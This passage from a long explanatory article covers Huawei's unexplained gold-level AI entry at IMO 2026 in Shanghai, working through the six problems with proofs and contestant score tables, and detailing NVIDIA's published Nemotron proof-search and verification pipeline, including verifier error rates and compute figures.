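Rewards are easy to assign when a problem has a numerical answer, because a program can compare it with the correct one. A proof needs a grader that can follow the argument, and Huawei has not disclosed whether it trained any model with such a grader. The mathematical training 李 described also differs from the competition agent because the model answers in a single turn, while a tool-using agent of the sort 钟 described works over many turns. The code does use several turns of reasoning and action for programming tasks. The released code shows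 that Huawei could train a model for mathematics on its own chips, but not how it built its IMO entry.

The technical report presents results for 2.0 Pro and Flash but does not compare them with any other company's models. 智东西 reported that the two did well on tests of general ability, reasoning and agent tasks, while Huawei acknowledged that they clearly trailed the best models in complex software engineering. In August, Open Source For You noted that no independent benchmarking organisation had verified the performance claims. Even verified scores on ordinary mathematics benchmarks would be weak evidence for the IMO link, because most of these benchmarks check only the final answer, not a proof.

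### What the model could do in one session

Huawei's published speeds for 2.0 Pro allow a rough estimate of how much text the model could produce in an exam session. The estimate assumes that the agent used this model and that Huawei had the same four and a half hours as NVIDIA, neither of which is confirmed.

The model's top speed is one token every 9.55 milliseconds on Ascend hardware with 128,000 tokens of context, according to 智东西. At that speed, a single copy running continuously for 4.5 hours would produce about 1.7 million tokens. That is more than three times its context window, so the harness would have to condense the notes or start afresh several times.

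At a slower 20 milliseconds per token, each card can serve about 27 streams of text at once and produces 1,326 tokens per second in total, or 21 million over the session. A thousand cards would produce about 21 billion tokens, equivalent to several million short proofs, though most of that text would presumably be failed attempts, repeated checks or reasoning left out of the final proofs.

Asked why the model was relatively small, Yu said that Huawei's computing capacity largely went to other Chinese firms and that the company kept only a limited amount for itself. This doesn't indicate how much test-time compute the entry used, because a shortage that limits the size of a new model need not limit a run of two sessions. A contest takes far less compute than training. The 21 billion tokens from a thousand cards are less than a thousandth of the 34 trillion that Huawei used in pretraining.

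### The people behind the entry

Huawei has not named anyone who worked on the IMO entry. The announcement came from the account of its device cloud service, the part of the company that runs online services for its phones and other devices. That part of the company may have built the agent, but the announcement did not say which department did.

The physics text comes closest to identifying a person, quoting the unnamed head of research and development of the "Huawei Xiaoyi team". This person called the gold only a starting point and said that Huawei had entered to explore the limits of AI on complex scientific problems, not to beat humans in an exam. The person's title shows that Celia has its own development team and head. That team most likely built the mathematics agent too, since both entries carried the Celia name and came within ten days of each other.

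A different group publishes the openPangu models. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) attributes the September release to Huawei's Ascend Tribe, which publishes on the code-hosting site GitCode. If the agent ran on openPangu 2.0 Pro, Ascend Tribe or the researchers behind its releases would deserve part of the credit for the score. There is no evidence that they took part in the contest, and Yu's only documented connection is launching the model.

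NVIDIA's entry has a paper with named authors, but Huawei has not disclosed the size of its team or whether it included mathematicians or former IMO contestants. Such people could have greatly influenced the system before the contest without breaking the rule against human intervention, for instance by writing training problems or grading practice proofs.

### Plans for the Celia app

In the physics announcement, Huawei also promised to bring the technology behind that result to users through gradual updates of the app. For students, it listed deriving formulas, verifying theories and analysing complicated charts, with more personalised explanations. The announcement gave no dates, did not specify whether users outside China would get these functions, and included no separate promise about the mathematics agent.

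An app with the same architecture as the competition agent might not perform as well. The agent can spend hours on three problems, but phone users expect an answer within seconds or minutes, and Huawei has to pay for the computation behind every request. The app may therefore use the same kinds of checks and tools but make far fewer attempts at each question.

A model of this size would also have to run in a data centre, with the phone relaying questions and answers. Even the much smaller Flash is 52 gigabytes in a compressed version that mrexodia recommends for speed, which is more than a phone can hold in memory.

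Huawei has continued to develop the openPangu series for software developers. 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026) reported that openPangu-2.1-Pro became available on Huawei Cloud on 15 November. It listed improvements in building agents, programming and efficiency, and better performance in tasks such as research, operating HarmonyOS and writing apps for it, but no improvements in mathematics.

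## What full marks on the six problems required

A perfect score of 42 in Shanghai required six complete proofs in number theory, geometry, algebra and combinatorics. Most contestants on strong teams solved Problems 1, 4 and 5. Problems 2, 3 and 6 were much harder, and Problem 3 was the most common reason very good students missed a perfect score.

### The six problems

The official paper from the IMO (2026) opens with a game about divisors. There are 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard. Confucius repeatedly picks two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, and replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and their least common multiple divided by it, lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). Contestants must prove that exactly one number greater than 1 is eventually left, and that its value doesn't depend on his choices. The proof needs only school arithmetic once the solver has found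 a quantity that the moves never change.

Problem 2 is geometry. M and N are the midpoints of sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC, and two points K and L inside the triangle satisfy

∠KBA = ∠ACL, ∠LBK = ∠LNC, ∠LCK = ∠BMK

The task is to prove that the centre of the circle through A, K and L is equally far from M and N. This is difficult because the given angles are at B, C, M and N, with no obvious link to that circle. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) extends BK to meet AC at X, and CL to meet AB at Y. Each angle condition then puts four points on a common circle. The circle through A, K and L also passes through the midpoints of BY and CX, and a short calculation with lengths finishes the proof. Every step is elementary, but the solver has to think of adding X, Y and the two midpoints, which the problem never mentions.

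In Problem 3, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu share a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most n points on it, then Xiang marks at most n others. They cut the stick at all the marks and take turns claiming pieces, with Liu going first. For each n, contestants must find the greatest total length that Liu can guarantee. They need a good set of marks for Liu and a reply for Xiang that works against any marks Liu might choose.

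Problem 4 is another game. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle, and Mulan wins if the triangle ever has an angle of exactly θ, a size both players know in advance. On each turn Mulan cuts the triangle in two from a corner to the opposite side, and Shan-Yu throws one part away. Mulan can force a win exactly when θ is 180° divided by a whole number n ≥ 2. In Chen's proof, she wins once some angle is a multiple of θ, because she can keep slicing θ off it. If θ has any other value, Shan-Yu starts with a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ, and after every cut at least one of the two parts has the same property. A full solution needs both halves of the proof, though neither is long.

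Problem 5 asks for all functions f that take positive real numbers to positive real numbers and satisfy

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x · f(y))

for all positive x and y. The solutions are f(x) = x + c with c ≥ 0. Checking them takes one line, since the inequalities become the standard ones between three kinds of average of x and y + c. Ruling out every other function is harder. Chen applies f over and over to a starting number t and shows that the sequence t, f(t), f(f(t)), … rises in equal steps. Comparing sequences with different starting points then shows that the steps all have the same size, apart from awkward cases where f(t) = t, which need an argument of their own. It is easy to slip here. Chen's notes print the answer with c > 0, which leaves out f(x) = x, although the proof below it allows for that function.

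Problem 6 is about an infinite sequence that starts with any integer greater than 1. Each later term is the smallest larger number that has a common factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Contestants must prove that the gaps between terms follow a repeating pattern. Chen's example starts with 15:

15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54, …

These are the numbers from 15 upwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15, so the pattern repeats every 30, with eight terms each time. The term 42 introduces a new prime, 7, but excludes no further numbers, because any number that shares a factor with 18 = 2 · 3² also shares one with 42 = 2 · 3 · 7.

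The hard part is to prove that only finitely many primes affect the sequence, whatever the first term a₁ is. Chen shows that a prime p greater than a₁² never does. Suppose p divides some term t, which also shares a smaller prime q with a₁. Removing p from t and multiplying by a suitable power of q gives a smaller number that is still at least a₁ and is also in the sequence. All its prime factors divide t, so t excludes nothing new. Whether a number is in the sequence therefore depends on a finite list of primes, and the pattern repeats after at most the product of those primes.

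This argument depends on the sizes of the numbers, because the replacement must lie between a₁ and the term it replaces. Chen reports that some IMO coordinators tried to prove a more general statement that ignored size, and that it turned out to be false.

### How the contestants scored

The IMO publishes each team's marks problem by problem. The table below combines the marks of 36 contestants from six teams: China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the teams in 4th, 38th and 57th place. All six finished in the top half, so averages for the whole field would be lower.

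| Problem | Field | Scored 7 | Scored 2 to 6 | Scored 0 or 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | 33 | 2 | 1 | 6.8 |
| 2 | Geometry | 16 | 3 | 17 | 3.6 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | 7 | 21 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Combinatorial geometry | 30 | 3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | Algebra | 22 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | Number theory | 12 | 1 | 23 | 2.7 |

Six of the seven students with perfect scores are among these 36. Of the other 30, ten solved Problem 2, six solved Problem 6 and only two solved Problem 3. Those six who solved Problem 6 all lost marks on Problem 3. Two of them, an American and a member of the fourth-placed team, scored 39 points, with four points on Problem 3 and full marks on everything else.

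Even on the American team, nobody without a perfect score got more than four points for Problem 3, according to the IMO. The IMO table shows that five of the six British students got at most one point on Problem 3 and at most one on Problem 6, as did the entire team ranked 57th. Moshkov and colleagues reported that NVIDIA's officially marked AI entry also got one point on each.

Of the seven partial scores on Problem 3, six are fours and one is a three. The marking scheme is not public, but this pattern would make sense if one half of the solution was worth about four points. That half was probably the proof that Liu's best marks guarantee his share, since Chen describes a common failed approach to the other half, Xiang's reply.

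Results on Problem 2, the geometry problem, were less predictable. One Chinese gold medallist solved Problem 6 but scored zero on Problem 2. So did a gold medallist from the 38th-placed team who solved Problem 3, which almost no one solved. On Problem 5, seven of the ten partial scores were fives and sixes, so those students probably had almost all of the proof but left a gap or mishandled a case.

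The 2025 paper had been much more lopsided. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2025), who helped to mark both contests, called its first five problems surprisingly accessible and the sixth "brutal". Forty-five students tied on 35 points, the same score as Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, 35 points earned 17th place. A system that could solve only the more accessible problems would have done far worse in 2026, when those problems (1, 4 and 5) were worth 21 points in total, eight short of gold.

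vEnhance had hoped to see how AI models would do on problems between those two extremes, and the 2026 paper had several. The human scores are only a rough guide to how hard those problems were for Huawei's system, though, since some students may have got nothing on Problem 2 simply because they ran out of time.

### A complete proof of Problem 1

A proof for Problem 1 must show that the moves eventually end, that exactly one number greater than 1 then remains, and that the starting numbers determine its value.

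After a move, the product of the two new numbers is lcm(m, n), which equals mn/gcd(m, n). If m and n have a common factor greater than 1, this is at most half of mn, so the product of all the numbers on the board falls by at least half. Otherwise, m and n become 1 and mn. The product then stays the same, but the board has one fewer number greater than 1. The count of such numbers never rises, because Confucius may not pick a 1.

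Let P be the product of the 2026 starting numbers. The product can halve at most log₂ P times. A move on two numbers with no common factor can happen at most 2025 times, because each such move reduces the count of numbers greater than 1 by one and leaves at least one of them. Confucius must therefore stop after at most log₂ P + 2025 moves.

He can stop only when the board no longer has two numbers greater than 1, so at most one is left. At least one is left because every move produces a number greater than 1, which is gcd(m, n) if m and n have a common factor greater than 1 and mn if they don't. This proves part (a), and the remaining number is M.

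For part (b), choose any prime p. Suppose p occurs a times in the factorisation of one of the chosen numbers and b times in the other, with a ≤ b. Then it occurs a times in their greatest common divisor and b times in their least common multiple. Dividing the second by the first leaves b − a, so the move changes the exponents as follows:

(a, b) → (a, b − a)

A whole number that divides both a and b also divides b − a, and one that divides both a and b − a also divides b. The pairs (a, b) and (a, b − a) therefore have the same greatest common divisor. The other exponents on the board stay the same, so no move changes the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of p.

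At the end, every number except M is 1 and has exponent 0, which does not affect a greatest common divisor. So for every prime p,

exponent of p in M = gcd of the exponents of p in the starting numbers

The right-hand side does not depend on Confucius's choices, and a number is determined by its prime exponents. This proves that M is always the same.

A board with just 64 and 16 shows the mechanism. These are 2⁶ and 2⁴, and the moves go like this:

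| Numbers | Exponents of 2 | gcd of the exponents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 16 | 6, 4 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 16, 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 64 |
| 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 4, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |

The exponents change as in Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Chen describes the problem as essentially this method for 2026 numbers. Starting from 64 and 16, the last number is 2² = 4. The greatest common divisor of 64 and 16 is 16, so the obvious first guess for M, the greatest common divisor of the starting numbers, is wrong.

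With only two numbers Confucius has no choice, but with 12, 18 and 5 he can choose which two to replace first. If he starts with 12 and 18, they become 6 and 6, which become 6 and 1. The 6 and the 5 then become 1 and 30. If he starts with 12 and 5, they become 1 and 60. Then 60 and 18 become 6 and 30, which become 6 and 5, and these again become 1 and 30.

### How a convincing proof can be incomplete

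A marker would check that a solution to Problem 1 identifies an invariant, a quantity that the moves don't change, and explains why the moves must end and why they always leave at least one number greater than 1. A proof that lacks any of these can still read well.

A contestant who writes that Confucius continues until one number is left, and then uses the invariant to find that number, gets the right formula for M but has assumed that the game ends. Claiming that the product falls with every move would not repair the proof, because 4 and 9 become 1 and 36, which leaves the product unchanged at 36. The proof also has to count the numbers greater than 1.

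The gap is harder to spot when a contestant proves that the moves end and concludes that exactly one number greater than 1 must be left, since two would allow another move. That reasoning shows only that at most one is left. Suppose the rule instead turned m and n into 1 and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). The moves would still run out with at most one number greater than 1 left, but 8 and 8 would become 1 and 1, leaving none. The contestant's argument also works for this altered game, so it can't prove part (a). The contestant could fill the gap with the invariant instead of looking at each move. Some prime divides one of the starting numbers, so the greatest common divisor of its exponents starts positive and stays positive, whereas it would be 0 if every number became 1.

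A contestant cannot prove part (b) without the invariant, no matter how many boards they try. In other games of this kind, the result depends on the order of the moves. For example, if Confucius replaced m and n with 1 and mn + 1, a board with 2, 3 and 4 could end in 29 if he combined 2 and 3 first, or 27 if he combined 3 and 4 first.

The marking scheme determines how many points each omission would have lost in Shanghai. In an account of the earlier contests, vEnhance explains that coordinators write a scheme by first solving the problem themselves, then trying to anticipate how students might get partway, without having seen any scripts. For one problem in 2024, most scripts earned zero, one or seven points. The scheme for Problem 3 in 2025 was so harsh that vEnhance several times had to call over the coordinator in charge to assure a team leader that it really was that strict.

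### The key idea in Problem 3

The answer to the stick problem is that Liu can guarantee

2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

This is 2/3 of the stick when each player has one mark, 4/7 when each has two and 8/15 when each has three. As n grows, it approaches a half.

Chen's solution starts by simplifying the game. Each player should always take the longest piece available. If the pieces from longest to shortest are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, Liu gets the first, third, fifth and so on, and finishes ahead of Xiang by

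G = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …

Liu and Xiang together have the whole stick, which has length 1, so Liu's share is (1 + G)/2, where G is Liu's share minus Xiang's. Xiang wants to make G as small as possible, and two pieces of equal length help him because their lengths cancel in G.

Suppose Liu divides a stick of length 10 into segments of 5, 3 and 2. Xiang can cut the 5 into 3 and 2, which leaves two pieces of each length, so each player gets exactly half. This works because one group of segments, the 5, is as long as another, the 3 and the 2 together.

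In general, Xiang looks for two separate groups of segments with nearly equal total lengths. He lays them side by side and copies every cut in one group onto the other. This gives matching pairs of pieces and, at the end of the longer group, a leftover as long as the difference between the two totals. He halves every segment that is in neither group or lies entirely within the leftover. This takes at most n marks, and Liu's lead is no greater than the difference between the two totals.

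Xiang can always find two groups whose totals are close enough. Liu's n + 1 segments form 2ⁿ⁺¹ different groups, counting the empty one, and every total lies between 0 and 1. Sorted by size, these totals have 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 gaps between them, so at least one gap is no bigger than 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang takes the two groups on either side of that gap and removes any segments they share, which doesn't change the difference. Liu's lead is therefore at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which gives the share above.

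Many people who tried the problem looked for a simpler reply. Xiang takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts from it a copy of the second longest, then repeats this with the pieces that remain unmatched. Chen's counterexample is a stick of length 31 in segments of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. With four marks Xiang should be able to hold Liu's lead to at most 1, but this method leaves a lead of at least 1.01, whichever choices Xiang makes. That is so close to 1 that someone testing the method on a few sticks could easily believe it works. Xiang can cut the lead to 0.05 by comparing groups of segments instead, since 6.42, 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 12.85, close to 12.80.

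The other half of the solution shows that Liu can guarantee this share by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. If the shortest segment has length 1, any two different groups of segments have different whole-number totals, so their totals differ by at least 1. It remains to show that Xiang can't reduce Liu's lead below 1.

Chen does this with a diagram. If Xiang makes fewer than n cuts, Chen adds pieces of length zero to make up the number. Chen then pairs the longest piece with the second longest, the third with the fourth and so on, which leaves the shortest piece unpaired. The diagram has a dot for each of Liu's segments and an extra dot for a segment of length zero. For each pair of pieces, Chen draws a line between the dots for the segments they came from. One more line joins the extra dot to the dot for the segment that contained the unpaired piece. The diagram has n +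 2 dots but only n + 1 lines, so some connected part of it has no loops.

The dots in that part split into two sides, with every line running from one side to the other. The difference in total length between the sides is made up of the differences within the pairs, plus the unpaired piece if it belongs to that part. Together these add up to at most G, even if none of them cancel. Since the two sides are different groups of segments, their totals differ by at least 1, so G is at least 1.

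Huawei's solutions are not publicly known, so it is unclear whether Celia compared groups of segments, as Chen does, or solved the problem another way.

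## An officially marked entry with a published method: NVIDIA's Nemotron

NVIDIA, the American chip company, scored 30 points in Shanghai, 12 fewer than Huawei. Moshkov and colleagues have published the method, and NVIDIA has released the model weights, training data, code and submitted proofs, with a record of the computation each problem took. Official IMO markers graded these proofs, whereas NVIDIA's earlier gold-level result, on the 2025 problems, relied on the company's own grading. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that a co-author who had won IMO gold in 2015 scored those solutions.

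NVIDIA's entry shows how a system can write natural-language proofs under the conditions of the 2026 contest, but not how Celia did it. Huawei says its agent used tools, whereas NVIDIA's system had none, and the two may have little in common beyond checking their own work.

Few companies publish as much as NVIDIA did. *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方* (郑, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, dates the release to 9 September. 郑 reports that two days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, jointly criticised how quickly AI results in mathematics were coming out, often without enough time for anyone to check the proofs or reproduce the work.

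### How the system searches for a proof

The system takes each problem as the organisers supply it, in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, and returns a proof in ordinary prose, with no translation at either step. Google DeepMind explained in 2025 that its systems the year before had needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and then translate the proofs back. Because NVIDIA's system has no proof checker, algebra program or internet access, it can find a mistake only by having a language model read the proof.

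The system uses three checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model that NVIDIA released in June 2026. One is the unchanged general model. NVIDIA trained the other two further on olympiad proofs, one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning (RL).

In the first round, each checkpoint receives eight different prompts and answers each of them 16 times:

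3 × 8 × 16 = 384 attempts

The prompts steer the model towards different kinds of proof. One has it find and prove small lemmas before assembling the solution. Another has it compare at least three routes and keep the one whose critical steps it can justify. A third has it try to refute its own answer with boundary cases, and a fourth has it look for an invariant, the kind of argument that solves Problem 1. All eight require the model to end by evaluating its proof and stating any gaps. According to the standard prompt, the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

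In the verification stage, the RL and SFT specialists each judge every proof eight times, without seeing a reference solution. They give a proof 1 if it is complete and correct, 0.5 if it is generally right but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe omission. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.

Each judgment also includes a written critique. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs found so far and puts each into a prompt with up to eight of its critiques. Every checkpoint then writes four new versions from each prompt:

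16 × 3 × 4 = 192 attempts

The verifiers judge these in the same way, and the new proofs join the old ones in a common pool. A promising draft from the first round can therefore come back in the third if later drafts are worse. The search lasts at most eight rounds, so one problem can produce up to 1,728 proofs (384 in the first round and 192 in each later round) and about 27,600 judgments.

Huang and Yang had already used a loop of this type with three commercial models in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Without the loop, when they picked the best of 32 answers, the models' accuracy on the 2025 problems ranged from 21% to 38%. With it, each model solved five of the six problems. NVIDIA based its version on DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

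### How it picks the proof to submit

When one checkpoint produces an accepted proof, the system stops using it to generate more proofs, but the other two checkpoints finish the round. A problem can therefore end with up to three accepted proofs, one from each checkpoint.

To choose between the finalists, all three checkpoints score each proof 16 times on the IMO's scale of zero to seven, which gives 48 scores per proof. The checkpoint must first draw up a marking scheme from the problem alone, with at least four of the seven points for the main idea and critical steps and the rest for routine work. It then awards points for what the proof has established. The proof with the highest average goes to the IMO, and the shorter proof wins a tie.

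If no proof has passed by the end of the search, the highest-ranked one in the pool becomes the only finalist. The system therefore always has a proof to submit, even when its own verifiers have found flaws in it.

### Training the specialists

The base model is a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of which are active for each token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on the model, the router in each expert layer picks 22 of 512 experts. The model combines attention with Mamba, a type of layer that uses less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. This makes long outputs faster to generate, and they account for most of the work in a proof search.

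For the SFT specialist, NVIDIA started with 15,879 hard proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from DeepSeek, wrote several proofs of each, at up to 400,000 tokens per attempt, and revised the failures in up to three further rounds. It also produced examples of verification, and of "meta-verification", in which a model assesses whether a verifier's criticism is fair. After filtering, 414,890 examples remained:

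| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 |
| Judging a proof | 236,360 |
| Judging a judgment | 52,016 |

More than half of the examples therefore teach the model to judge proofs, and only about one in seven teaches it to write a proof from scratch. 郑 points out that revision matters so much on hard problems because many attempts have a sound structure but fail at one lemma or boundary case, and a model that can only start over loses that structure.

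NVIDIA trained the RL specialist on 9,597 problems that the general model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Problems that the model always or never solves give reinforcement learning nothing to compare. During training, the model wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and the reward for each proof depended on its quality. NVIDIA dropped a second reward, used in DeepSeekMath-V2, for the model's assessment of its own work. A training run used 1,088 GPUs, 64 of them only for judging proofs.

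### What each part contributed

Moshkov and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 30 problems. Twenty came from a previously unpublished set of 200 that NVIDIA had commissioned with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent competitions. Three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, graded the proofs. If their marks for a proof were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise each model graded it again using the others' assessments, and the lowest new mark counted.

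The table shows how many problems had an accepted proof after various rounds, first for each checkpoint working alone and then for all three together. The last row gives the jury's total score out of 210, which includes the best available proof for each problem that never had an accepted one.

| | General model | RL | SFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| After round 2 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 23 |
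| After round 4 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| After round 8 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 25 |
| Jury total | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

Revision raised the general model's total from five accepted problems to 23 with no further training. Some of that gain must come from having more attempts, since each round adds 128. The specialists started higher but finished with about the same number of accepted problems, although the RL specialist did better with the jury.

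Using all three together was faster but also took more computation, so the comparison with a single checkpoint is not quite fair. A separate test of the first round corrects for this. With 128 attempts per problem, the RL specialist earned 135 points from the jury, and with 256 attempts it earned only 139. Replacing the extra 128 attempts with 64 from the SFT specialist, which writes longer answers, used about the same number of tokens and raised the total to 159. The specialists were good at different problems. At 128 attempts each, they had accepted proofs for 18 problems between them, but both had solved only six of these. With twice as many attempts, the RL specialist solved just one of the five problems that only the SFT specialist had solved.

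The general model added nothing in the first round. NVIDIA kept it because its drafts added variety for the later rounds, though the published experiments do not measure that benefit separately.

Several more elaborate ideas failed to help. In one experiment, the system collected lessons from all earlier attempts and added them to each revision prompt. On the 51 problems that remained after a first round, this version solved more than the ordinary loop at first, but after ten rounds it had solved 42 and the ordinary loop 44. In another test, the model solved 22 of 47 problems whether or not it was asked to combine four different drafts.

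NVIDIA tried unsuccessfully to save computation by judging each first draft three times instead of 64 and keeping only the top 32. It took problems that the full system had solved and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The reduced method would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases. Human experts checked 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The other proof was for a problem whose statement lacked some assumptions.

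### How often the verifiers are wrong

NVIDIA required a unanimous vote to accept a proof because, in this system, accepting a bad proof does far more harm than rejecting a good one. Acceptance ends the search, so the system can't repair a bad proof later. A good proof that is rejected stays near the top of the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better turns up.

Moshkov and colleagues measured both errors for several voting rules on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if the jury gave it seven points. They deliberately included many difficult proofs with high scores, so the error rates would probably differ in an ordinary pool.

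| Verifiers and rule | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 votes of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT, 16 of 16 (used in Shanghai) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting four correct proofs out of five sounds absurd, but it follows almost automatically from unanimity. Suppose a verifier recognises a correct proof 90% of the time and its judgments are independent. The chance that all 16 are favourable is

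0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

so the panel would still reject 81% of correct proofs.

The same arithmetic shows that the judgments are not independent. If 16 independent judgments each had an even chance of accepting a bad proof, all 16 would accept it about once in 65,000 tries. The actual panel accepted about one bad proof in 90. Nearly all the judgments evidently miss some of the same errors, and more votes from the same models do little to catch them.

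One of the accepted proofs wrongly assumed that the columns of an arrangement could be swapped without changing the problem, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. The jury gave it zero. The RL and SFT specialists had passed it unanimously, and when NVIDIA later had the general model judge it eight more times, all eight judgments were favourable. 郑 attributes this to the checkpoints' common origin, since they share most of their knowledge and habits of reasoning. The evidence here supports that explanation, because models from other companies did catch the error.

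The low error rate in the table can also mislead, because 1.1% is the share of incorrect proofs that the panel accepted, not the share of accepted proofs that were imperfect. The panel accepted 25 proofs, and two of them (8%) fell short of full marks: the one with the false symmetry and one that lost a point over a small formality. If the same rate applied at an IMO and the errors were independent, six accepted proofs would all earn full marks only about 61% of the time.

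郑 suggests verifiers that fail in different ways: other base models, programs that hunt for counterexamples, algebra software, and formal provers for parts of an argument. The system in *Magenta* (2026) goes furthest towards using formal provers. Lean checks a formal proof, then a judge compares that proof with the written solution and rejects the pair if the prose contains an argument that the formal version lacks. This comparison still depends on a model's judgment.

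### The run in Shanghai

NVIDIA scored 30 points, one more than gold required, with four complete solutions and one point on each of the other two problems. The table below shows the resources the system used on each problem, first up to when the submitted proof became available and then up to when the system stopped working on the problem.

| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens to proof | Tokens in total | GPU-hours in total |
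|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million | 1,246 |
| All six | 30 | | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 4,785 |

Problems 1, 4 and 5 were much easier for the system than the rest, as they were for strong students. It produced a correct proof of each in the first round. Problem 2, the geometry problem, was the only solved problem that needed a revision, and it took 40 times as many tokens as Problem 1.

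All four full-mark proofs had passed the final selection within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the submissions for Problems 3 and 6 were settled within 100 minutes. The remaining 170 minutes or more of each session produced nothing better, so most of the tokens went on work that did not affect the result. The system was finishing rounds it had already begun on the four solved problems and searching unsuccessfully for better solutions to Problems 3 and 6. The system used 56% of all its tokens on these two problems and earned two points for them.

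NVIDIA used an average of more than 500 GPUs over the nine hours of the two sessions. They were GB200s, which are among the company's most powerful chips.

The searches for Problems 3 and 6 ran until the deadline because no proof of either had received a unanimous vote. NVIDIA submitted the highest-ranked draft for each. For Problem 3, that draft came from the first round, and another 535 million tokens did not produce a higher-ranked one.

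### The disagreement over Problems 3 and 6

During the contest, the system kept a running estimate of its score by converting the verifiers' averages to the 42-point scale. The estimate was about 32 at the deadline, and the outside jury that marked the leading proofs after the contest also gave about 32. Both were two points above the official score, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6.

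This error is fairly small. The four accepted proofs account for 28 of the 32 points, which leaves about four for Problems 3 and 6 together, compared with the two that the official markers gave. Neither panel of models graded the two solutions as complete, but both gave them more partial credit than the markers did.

Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, the common origin of the Nemotron checkpoints can't be the whole cause, because the jury's models came from three other companies. Another possible explanation is that neither panel had the official marking schemes, which often give almost nothing for a partial solution. A judge could understand exactly what a proof of Problem 3 had established and think it worth two or three points when the scheme allowed only one. The published totals don't show whether the judges were too generous because they misjudged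 the mathematics or because they didn't know the scheme.

The system found the better, post-deadline proof of Problem 6 in its eighth and last round, using another 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours. Mathematicians unofficially gave it four points, which would have raised the total to 33, but they also worked without the official scheme, so the IMO's markers might have given it fewer. 郑 treats the verifiers' rejection of this proof as another error because it suppressed something of value. That seems too harsh, since a four-point proof is incomplete. The verifiers were right to reject it while still ranking it above the version NVIDIA had submitted.

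NVIDIA's result on Problem 3 did not improve at all, even with extra hours of the same search. Huawei's agent got full marks on both problems, so it must have had some advantage over NVIDIA's on them, such as a stronger model, useful tools, a better search or much more computation. A loop of writing, checking and rewriting does not by itself explain the 42 points, although a better model in the same loop might have earned them.

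### What the computation amounts to

A common rule of thumb converts tokens into arithmetic. For each token, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition with every active parameter, which gives

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

For NVIDIA's run of 2.31 billion tokens with 55 billion active parameters, this comes to

2 × (55 × 10⁹) × (2.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰

The true figure is higher, because the rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, and the token count covers only the text the models generated, not the proofs and critiques they processed as input.

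A model with fewer active parameters would need less arithmetic for the same amount of text. OpenPangu 2.0 Pro, the Huawei model that one news site linked to the IMO entry, has 18 billion, according to Open Source For You. At 2.31 billion tokens it would need

2 × (18 × 10⁹) × (2.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁹

or about a third as much. This is no estimate of Celia's compute, because Huawei has confirmed neither the model nor the number of tokens. The number of tokens could easily be ten times higher or lower. NVIDIA's own figures vary by a factor of 56 between the first correct proof of Problem 1 and the unsuccessful submission on Problem 6.

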